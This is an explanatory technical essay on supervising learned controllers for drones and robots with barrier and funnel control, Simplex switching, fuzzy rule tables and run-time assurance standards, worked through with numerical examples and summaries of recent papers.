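Gomez and Cruz-Ancona (2025), in *Safe Sliding Mode Control in Position for Double Integrator Systems*, name chatter and the need for a known limit as the two drawbacks of the sign term. They ease both with a gain that grows without bound near the edge of the permitted band. On the one-variable plant, such a correction would be

u_s = −x / (1 − |x|).

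If the plant pushes outwards at 2 and the network at 4, x settles at 0.857. If drift raises the plant's push to 3, x settles at 0.875. The change that destroyed the earlier guarantee now moves the plant by less than 0.02. The correction also passes smoothly through zero, which removes the cause of chattering there. Gomez and Cruz-Ancona still rely on an overestimate of the disturbance until the state is well inside the band. Some older self-adjusting gains rise until the error is under control and then fall. According to *Barrier Function-Based Adaptive Continuous Higher-Order Sliding Mode Controllers with Unbounded Perturbations* (2022), these keep the error bounded, but designers cannot choose the bound's size beforehand.

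The actuator's strength limits what the correction can do. *New Class K_infinity Function-Based Adaptive Sliding Mode Control Design* (2020) states that the barrier method needs a maximum control signal larger than the disturbance at every moment, and simulates a disturbance of 2·sin t with a control limit of 1.9. In the one-variable example, an actuator limited to a total command of 2.5 could not hold the plant against a push of 3. Once x passes 1, the denominator is negative and the correction pushes x further out, so the software needs a separate rule for that case.

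Funnel control applies the same idea to plants in which the command sets an acceleration. Bold, Lanza and Worthmann (2025), in *Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control*, use it to supervise a controller that learns a model while it runs. The engineer chooses a tolerance E for the tracking error, which may change over time. For a constant tolerance and errors measured as desired minus actual output, the supervisor computes

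e₁ = e/E

e₂ = ė/E + e₁/(1 − e₁²)

u_F = e₂/(1 − e₂²).

No plant parameter appears in these formulas. To leave the learned controller alone in ordinary operation, Bold and colleagues multiply u_F by the amount by which |e₂| exceeds a threshold, and by zero below it. These are the values for a tolerance of 1 m, a steady error and their threshold of 0.75:

| Error | e₂ | u_F | Correction added |
|---|---|---|---|
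| 30 cm | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60 cm | 0.94 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| 61.5 cm | 0.99 | 46 | 11 |

The correction grows sevenfold over the last 1.5 cm. A lower threshold makes the supervisor act earlier and more gently, but also more often. To prevent chatter, the supervisor stays on briefly after the error returns to the safe region.

In simulations of an oscillator, the supervisor intervened three times while the target was changing and kept the error within tolerance. The learned controller's commands were limited to 2, but when it started with a single data point, the combined commands went well beyond that limit. The guarantee also requires continuous measurements and a known, unchanging direction of response, which the anti-skid brakes described earlier do not have.

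Three papers from 2026 extend the method. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* combines funnel control with a filter that changes the desired command as little as possible. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* proposes interrupting a learning controller at the threshold instead of adding to its command, and describes an earlier use of funnel control to safeguard PPO. *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* uses recorded motion to learn controllers that respect actuator limits.

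### An expert table on the same plant

An expert could also write a table for the one-variable plant, knowing only which way a command moves it and roughly how large a correction should be. Suppose the correction grows in proportion to x and reaches its maximum at |x| = 1. The network again pushes outwards at 4.

| Supervisor | Plant pushes at 2 | Plant pushes at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated term, η = 0.5 | x stays close to 1 | x escapes at 0.5 per second |
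| Barrier gain | x settles at 0.86 | x settles at 0.88 |
| Table, largest correction 5 | x escapes at 1 per second | x escapes at 2 per second |
| Table, largest correction 8 | x settles at 0.75 | x settles at 0.88 |

The stronger table does better than the calculated term after the drift, and it doesn't chatter because its output has no jumps. But the expert would need the limits used in the calculation to know that 8 is enough and 5 is not. Neither table could correct a larger command from the network, whereas the calculated term grows with |u_N|.

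An engineer who does know the limits can build them into a table. If the software restricts the network to commands between −4 and 4, and |f| never exceeds 3, the same proof holds at the edge of the range for any table whose outermost correction is above 7. The expert can fill in the rest by judgement. On a drone, thrust changes the vertical speed first and the height only later, so the proof would have to use a combination of e and ė.

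## The safety argument for a rule-based check beside a learned policy

Engineers can prove very little about what a neural network will do, but they may still hope to make it safe by running a few simple rules beside it. The argument for this rests on four premises:

1. People can read and review the rules.
2. The rules do not share the errors that the network acquired in training.
3. The rules respond to results, such as a growing tracking error, so they need no model of the fault.
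4. The engineer can limit the rules' authority over the plant, or make it final.

All four are plausible, but each of them fails for some of the designs that engineers have built.

### Readable rules can still be wrong

The quadcopter paper was published with a formula that contradicts its nine rules. Any reader can find this error by comparing the formula with the rules, but no one could find a similar error by reading the 91 parameters of one of the quadcopter's networks.

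Readable rules therefore make errors easier to find if someone reviews them. This advantage shrinks as the table grows, and it largely disappears if the table starts from random values and learns, as in the simulated anaesthesia controller. Engineers also cannot tell from the rules alone whether the plant responds in the expected direction or the whole loop is stable. The premise holds best for a small, fixed table that engineers have also tested on the plant.

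### Separate errors but shared sensors

An expert who writes rules from experience does not use the network's training data, so the rules may cover situations missing from the data. If a drone's network makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 1,000, and the rules miss one such mistake in 100, a dangerous mistake goes uncorrected on only one flight in 100,000. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated.

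A faulty sensor can make the network and the rules fail at the same time. If the height sensor reads half a metre too high, both receive an error of zero while the drone hovers half a metre too low. If such a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, the total risk rises to about one in 9,000, and better rules would hardly reduce it.

A second sensor of a different type helps, and so does checking the readings against each other. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, requires a consistency check on all data before the safety monitor uses them. For example, a drone's software could compare the measured height with the height estimated from the accelerometer.

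People can also be a common cause of failure. The same engineers may choose the training simulations and write the rules, and if none of them thought of a parcel that swings, neither the network nor the rules will allow for it.

### An error has to appear first

If the rules act on the tracking error, their designer does not have to list the possible faults. The rules give a sinking drone more thrust whether the cause is a parcel, a weak battery or a damaged propeller. However, they respond only after the drone starts to sink.

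Suppose a hovering drone's rotors can slow a fall by 5 m/s² at full thrust. If the network suddenly cuts the thrust to zero, the supervisor must restore full thrust within the times below to keep the drone from hitting the floor. Carrying a parcel that weighs a quarter as much as the drone reduces the maximum deceleration to 2 m/s².

| Height | Empty drone | With parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.37 s | 0.26 s |
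| 0.5 m | 0.19 s | 0.13 s |

The error's rate of change gives an earlier warning than the error. After a tenth of a second, the drone has fallen only 5 cm, but its speed is already 1 m/s, which triggers the largest correction under the scaling chosen earlier for a drone's height. The rules could therefore react in time from a height of 2 m, if the engineer allows them to command full thrust.

A monitor can react even sooner if it checks commands before they reach the rotors. ASTM allows it to watch the learned function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. Checking a command requires a model of the plant, though not of the fault, because whether a command is safe depends on how the plant behaves.

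The rules also respond only to the inputs that the engineer chose. Tracking error measures distance from a target, so a drone with no tracking error can still fly into a new wall. And if a policy chooses its own route, there is no desired path to compare with. The engineer can add monitors for such hazards, and ASTM's practice includes an arbitrator that chooses between them when they conflict. But someone has to anticipate each hazard first, which weakens the claim that the rules can handle the unexpected.

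### Limited authority and final authority

One set of rules cannot fully protect the plant from both a bad network and errors in the rules themselves. Limiting the correction protects against bad rules, but it also limits how much the rules can change a dangerous command. If the network commands a descent of 1 m/s and the correction cannot exceed 0.2 m/s, the drone still descends at 0.8 m/s. Giving the rules final authority protects against a bad network, but a reversed sign in the rule table can then crash a drone whose network works perfectly.

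Rules that only supply training targets, as on the quadcopter, lack two protections: they cannot veto a command, and nothing limits their total effect on the network.

Another danger arises when both layers adapt. In the earlier thrust example with a late measurement, a learning rate of 1.2 made the errors swing ever wider, while at a rate of 0.6 they die out. But if the network and a self-adjusting supervisor both correct the same thrust at a rate of 0.6, their corrections add up to 1.2 and the swings return. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Keeping the rule table fixed avoids it, as does letting only one layer learn at a time.

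### Handing over while recovery is still possible

The Simplex design puts one controller in charge at a time. The learned controller normally runs the plant, and a trusted controller is the backup. Engineers calculate in advance the set of states from which the trusted controller can still bring the plant to safety. A monitor switches to the trusted controller before the plant leaves that set.

Aircraft already use a similar arrangement, with a human in place of the network. ASTM gives the example of a ground collision avoidance system, and the US Air Force has fielded a version on its F-16s. The pilot flies until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes over, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

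The monitor has to act early because a takeover is not immediate. For example, if a takeover needs 0.1 seconds to take effect and the network can meanwhile accelerate the descent by up to 5 m/s², a drone descending at 2 m/s could drop about 0.23 m and reach 2.5 m/s in that time.

| | Empty drone | With parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance without delay | 0.40 m | 0.98 m |
| Lowest safe height for the takeover | 0.85 m | 1.76 m |

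A takeover at 0.85 m keeps the empty drone from hitting the floor, whatever the network commands within the assumed limit. The loaded drone would hit the floor at about 1.9 m/s, even though the monitor and the trusted controller both worked as designed. Simplex protects against unforeseen mistakes by the network, but drift can still make it fail. Because its guarantee depends on known limits, the engineer has to calculate the region for the heaviest load.

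### A hard switch compared with a graded correction

| | Simplex switch | Graded fuzzy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Small, lasting error | Does nothing below the threshold | Reduces it from the start |
| Dangerous command | Replaces it | Opposes it up to a limit |
| Effect on the control signal | May cause a jump | Changes it gradually |
| Main object of the safety analysis | Monitor, switch and trusted controller | Rules and network together |

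Graded correction is better than Simplex for a drone that sags slightly under a parcel. Simplex would either leave the sag uncorrected or replace the network for the rest of the flight, perhaps with a controller that flies worse.

Simplex has the advantage in the last row. After a handover the network has no influence, so engineers can analyse the recovery without understanding the network. With a graded correction, the network stays in the loop during an emergency, and the analysis has to cover every command it might give. Limiting the network's output makes the analysis easier, but also restricts what the network can do when it is right.

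ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jumps when one controller hands over to another, and recommends that they prevent frequent switching back and forth. A common way to prevent frequent switching is to use different thresholds for taking control and for returning it.

Graded corrections can also hide a failing network, because the tracking error stays small while the correction Δu grows. A simple precaution is to record Δu and raise an alarm if it stays large.

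### Returning control without losing progress

If a Simplex system never returned control to the network, a single false alarm would put the trusted controller in charge for the rest of the mission. But repeated handovers can stop a machine from finishing its task. In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) studied this problem for a wheeled robot that drives to a goal.

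The robot's policy is a frozen table that maps each range of distance, direction and speed to an acceleration. An energy-like number V measures how far the robot is from completing its task. Every 50 milliseconds the supervisor compares V before and after the last action. If V has not fallen enough, an adaptive recovery controller takes over.

The supervisor checks an action only after the robot has carried it out, so V may already have risen. Shahna and colleagues call this rise a debt. The policy regains control only after the recovery controller has lowered V by more than the largest possible debt.

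Suppose a bad action can raise V by at most 3, and each recovery must lower it by 5. Each recovery then starts with V at least 2 lower than the one before. If V is never above 100, there can be at most 51 recoveries, and the robot must eventually reach its goal. The proof requires exact measurements of the robot's state and calculations that cover every permitted disturbance. The researchers did not verify these conditions for the simulated robot or the real one.

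They compared several controllers in 20 simulated runs with the same starting points and disturbances.

| Controller | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20 |
| Recovery controller alone | 20 |
| Switching without the debt rule | 18 |
| Switching with the debt rule | 20 |

In the two failed runs, the supervisor stopped the robot because it found no permissible way to continue. Control returned to the policy about 40 times per run without the debt rule and 16 times with it. Each controller succeeded every time on its own, so in these runs the debt rule solved a problem that switching had created, and the results do not show that supervision made the robot safer.

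The real robot weighed 6,000 kg and drove 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. Recovery began eight times, and the policy regained control each time. These trials show that the switching works on a heavy machine, but they included no comparison with other supervisors.

A fuzzy supervisor could use the same idea by returning control to the neural network only after the error has fallen by more than one bad command could raise it.

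### What an override does to a policy with memory

A policy with memory faces another difficulty, because its memory keeps changing while another controller steers. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that had to cross a 20-metre square among ten other aircraft. The policy received the positions of at most three of them, and its destination was hidden for 40 of every 45 time steps, so it relied heavily on memory. A policy without memory succeeded about 10% of the time, even with only three other aircraft.

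The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once without interruption and once with a supervisor that steered for one or two seconds. They left out pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds afterwards, to avoid blaming the policy for the supervisor's mistakes. Even so, 15% of the interrupted flights ended in a later collision that the matching uninterrupted flight avoided.

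The changed flight path explains part of this, but the policy's memory also contributes. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, the later collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after an override made the results worse, because the policy also lost useful information. Long overrides did the most harm. In one test, a continuous two-second override caused 48% of otherwise successful missions to fail, compared with 30% for four half-second overrides.

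Conrad and colleagues then gave the policy two more inputs, the command it had last proposed and a signal indicating whether a supervisor had replaced that command. They tried three network designs for using this information. They trained all the policies, including the ordinary one, with overrides.

| | Ordinary policy | Policies with override inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after an override | 15% | 4–6% |
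| Successful missions lost | 23% | 7–14% |
| Successful missions lost, human overrides | about 65% | 21–25% |

The human tests used one operator and 40 flights per policy. In another test, a supervisor took over whenever an aircraft came within 2 m. One of the three designs still lost about 47% of otherwise successful missions, hardly better than the ordinary policy. All the tests were simulated, mostly with simple two-dimensional motion.

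Fuzzy corrections might cause a milder but more constant version of this problem, since they alter the command at almost every step. If a policy that adapts through memory, such as Eschmann and colleagues', stores its own commands instead of the corrected ones, it may adapt to the effect of the rules as if it were a property of the drone. Conrad and colleagues did not test small corrections, but feeding the executed command back to the policy would be a simple precaution.

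### Small corrections first, then a takeover

A supervisor can also combine the two approaches. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, placed a safety layer between a frozen policy and a simulated robot. The layer evaluates each action before the robot carries it out, and chooses one of three responses:

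- If the risk is low, or the robot is moving away from the nearest obstacle, it leaves the action unchanged.
- If the risk is moderate, it searches for a similar action with a lower estimated risk.
- If the risk is high and an obstacle is very close, a recovery network takes over.

The researchers tested each part separately in two mazes. The table shows the share of runs with at least one collision.

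| Protection | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 63% |
| Small corrections only | 46% | 46% |
| Takeover only | 42% | 51% |
| Both | 31% | 40% |

In one test, a robot arm moved objects over a wall. With takeovers alone, the arm was in collision for 3.3% of the time steps. Adding small corrections reduced this to 0.5%. The number of takeovers per run also fell from 12.6 to 10.8, evidently because early corrections kept the arm out of some emergencies. The arm completed its task about equally often in every version.

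In another maze test, an outside disturbance overrode the safety layer's commands for five steps and pushed the robot towards danger. The layer reduced the collision rate only from 78% to 66%, because it could not correct the robot during those steps.

The thesis supports combining graded corrections with a takeover, but it does not support the case for readable rules, because a neural network estimates the risk. That network's training also continued while the safety layer was active, and Chen and Nan warn that this can bias the network. When an intervention prevents a collision, the data record a dangerous state followed by a harmless result, so the network may gradually learn to underestimate the danger. A fixed fuzzy table could make the small corrections without this problem, but it would still need accurate distances to obstacles, which the simulator supplied here. Each of the two robot-arm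 tasks also relied on a single training run, so another run might give different results.

### What safety standards ask of a monitor

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report about systems whose correct operation protects people from harm. It covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, which is the role proposed for the rule table. Its chapter on control measures includes mechanisms that detect when to switch and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

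ISO/IEC also warn that continued learning undermines earlier tests, because the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. This concern applies to the retrained quadcopter network and to self-adjusting rule tables, but not to a table that stays fixed.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for such safety systems. The current edition dates from 2010, and voting on the first part of a new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

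The new edition sorts AI software into classes, which ISO/IEC use to show how far a technology can comply with existing safety standards. According to the draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the first part applies directly to class I. For class II, developers must also meet a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification is still being prepared, and the comment period for ISO/IEC's draft of its third part ended in April 2026. A fixed table of nine rules amounts to one line of arithmetic, which engineers can specify and test like any other software, so it should be much easier to approve than a second neural network.

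ASTM's practice, the most specific about monitors, describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions keep an untrusted function within safe bounds. It lists fuzzy logic among the reasons a function may count as untrusted. A fuzzy monitor could still qualify, because ASTM's test is whether there is enough evidence of rigorous development, but engineers would have to supply that evidence for both the rules and the software that runs them.

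Whether fuzzy rules fit the practice depends on their job.

| Job of the fuzzy rules | Fit with ASTM's practice |
|---|---|
| Decide when to switch | Possible, with a definite threshold |
| Control the aircraft after the switch | Possible, if the rules keep it within the bounds |
| Add Δu to the network's command | Difficult |
| Supply training targets | Only as part of the untrusted function |

ASTM requires the output to come from exactly one source at all times, either the untrusted function or a recovery function. This makes it difficult to add a fuzzy correction to a network's command, because the sum comes from both. A designer could treat the network and the fuzzy rules together as the untrusted function and put a separate monitor and trusted controller around them. The rules could then improve the flight, but the safety case would depend on the monitor and trusted controller.

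A fuzzy monitor would face further requirements. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and ASTM recommends that they specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. They must also calculate the states in which the protection works:

protected states = (states where a monitor can detect the problem) ∩ (states where a recovery function can handle it)

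The symbol ∩ means that both conditions have to hold, and ASTM allows the system to operate only in states where they do. The calculation is hard for a table based on expert judgement alone. The rules can run without a model of the plant, but the designer needs one to show where they work. For the parcel drone, this means setting a maximum load and making sure the drone never exceeds it.
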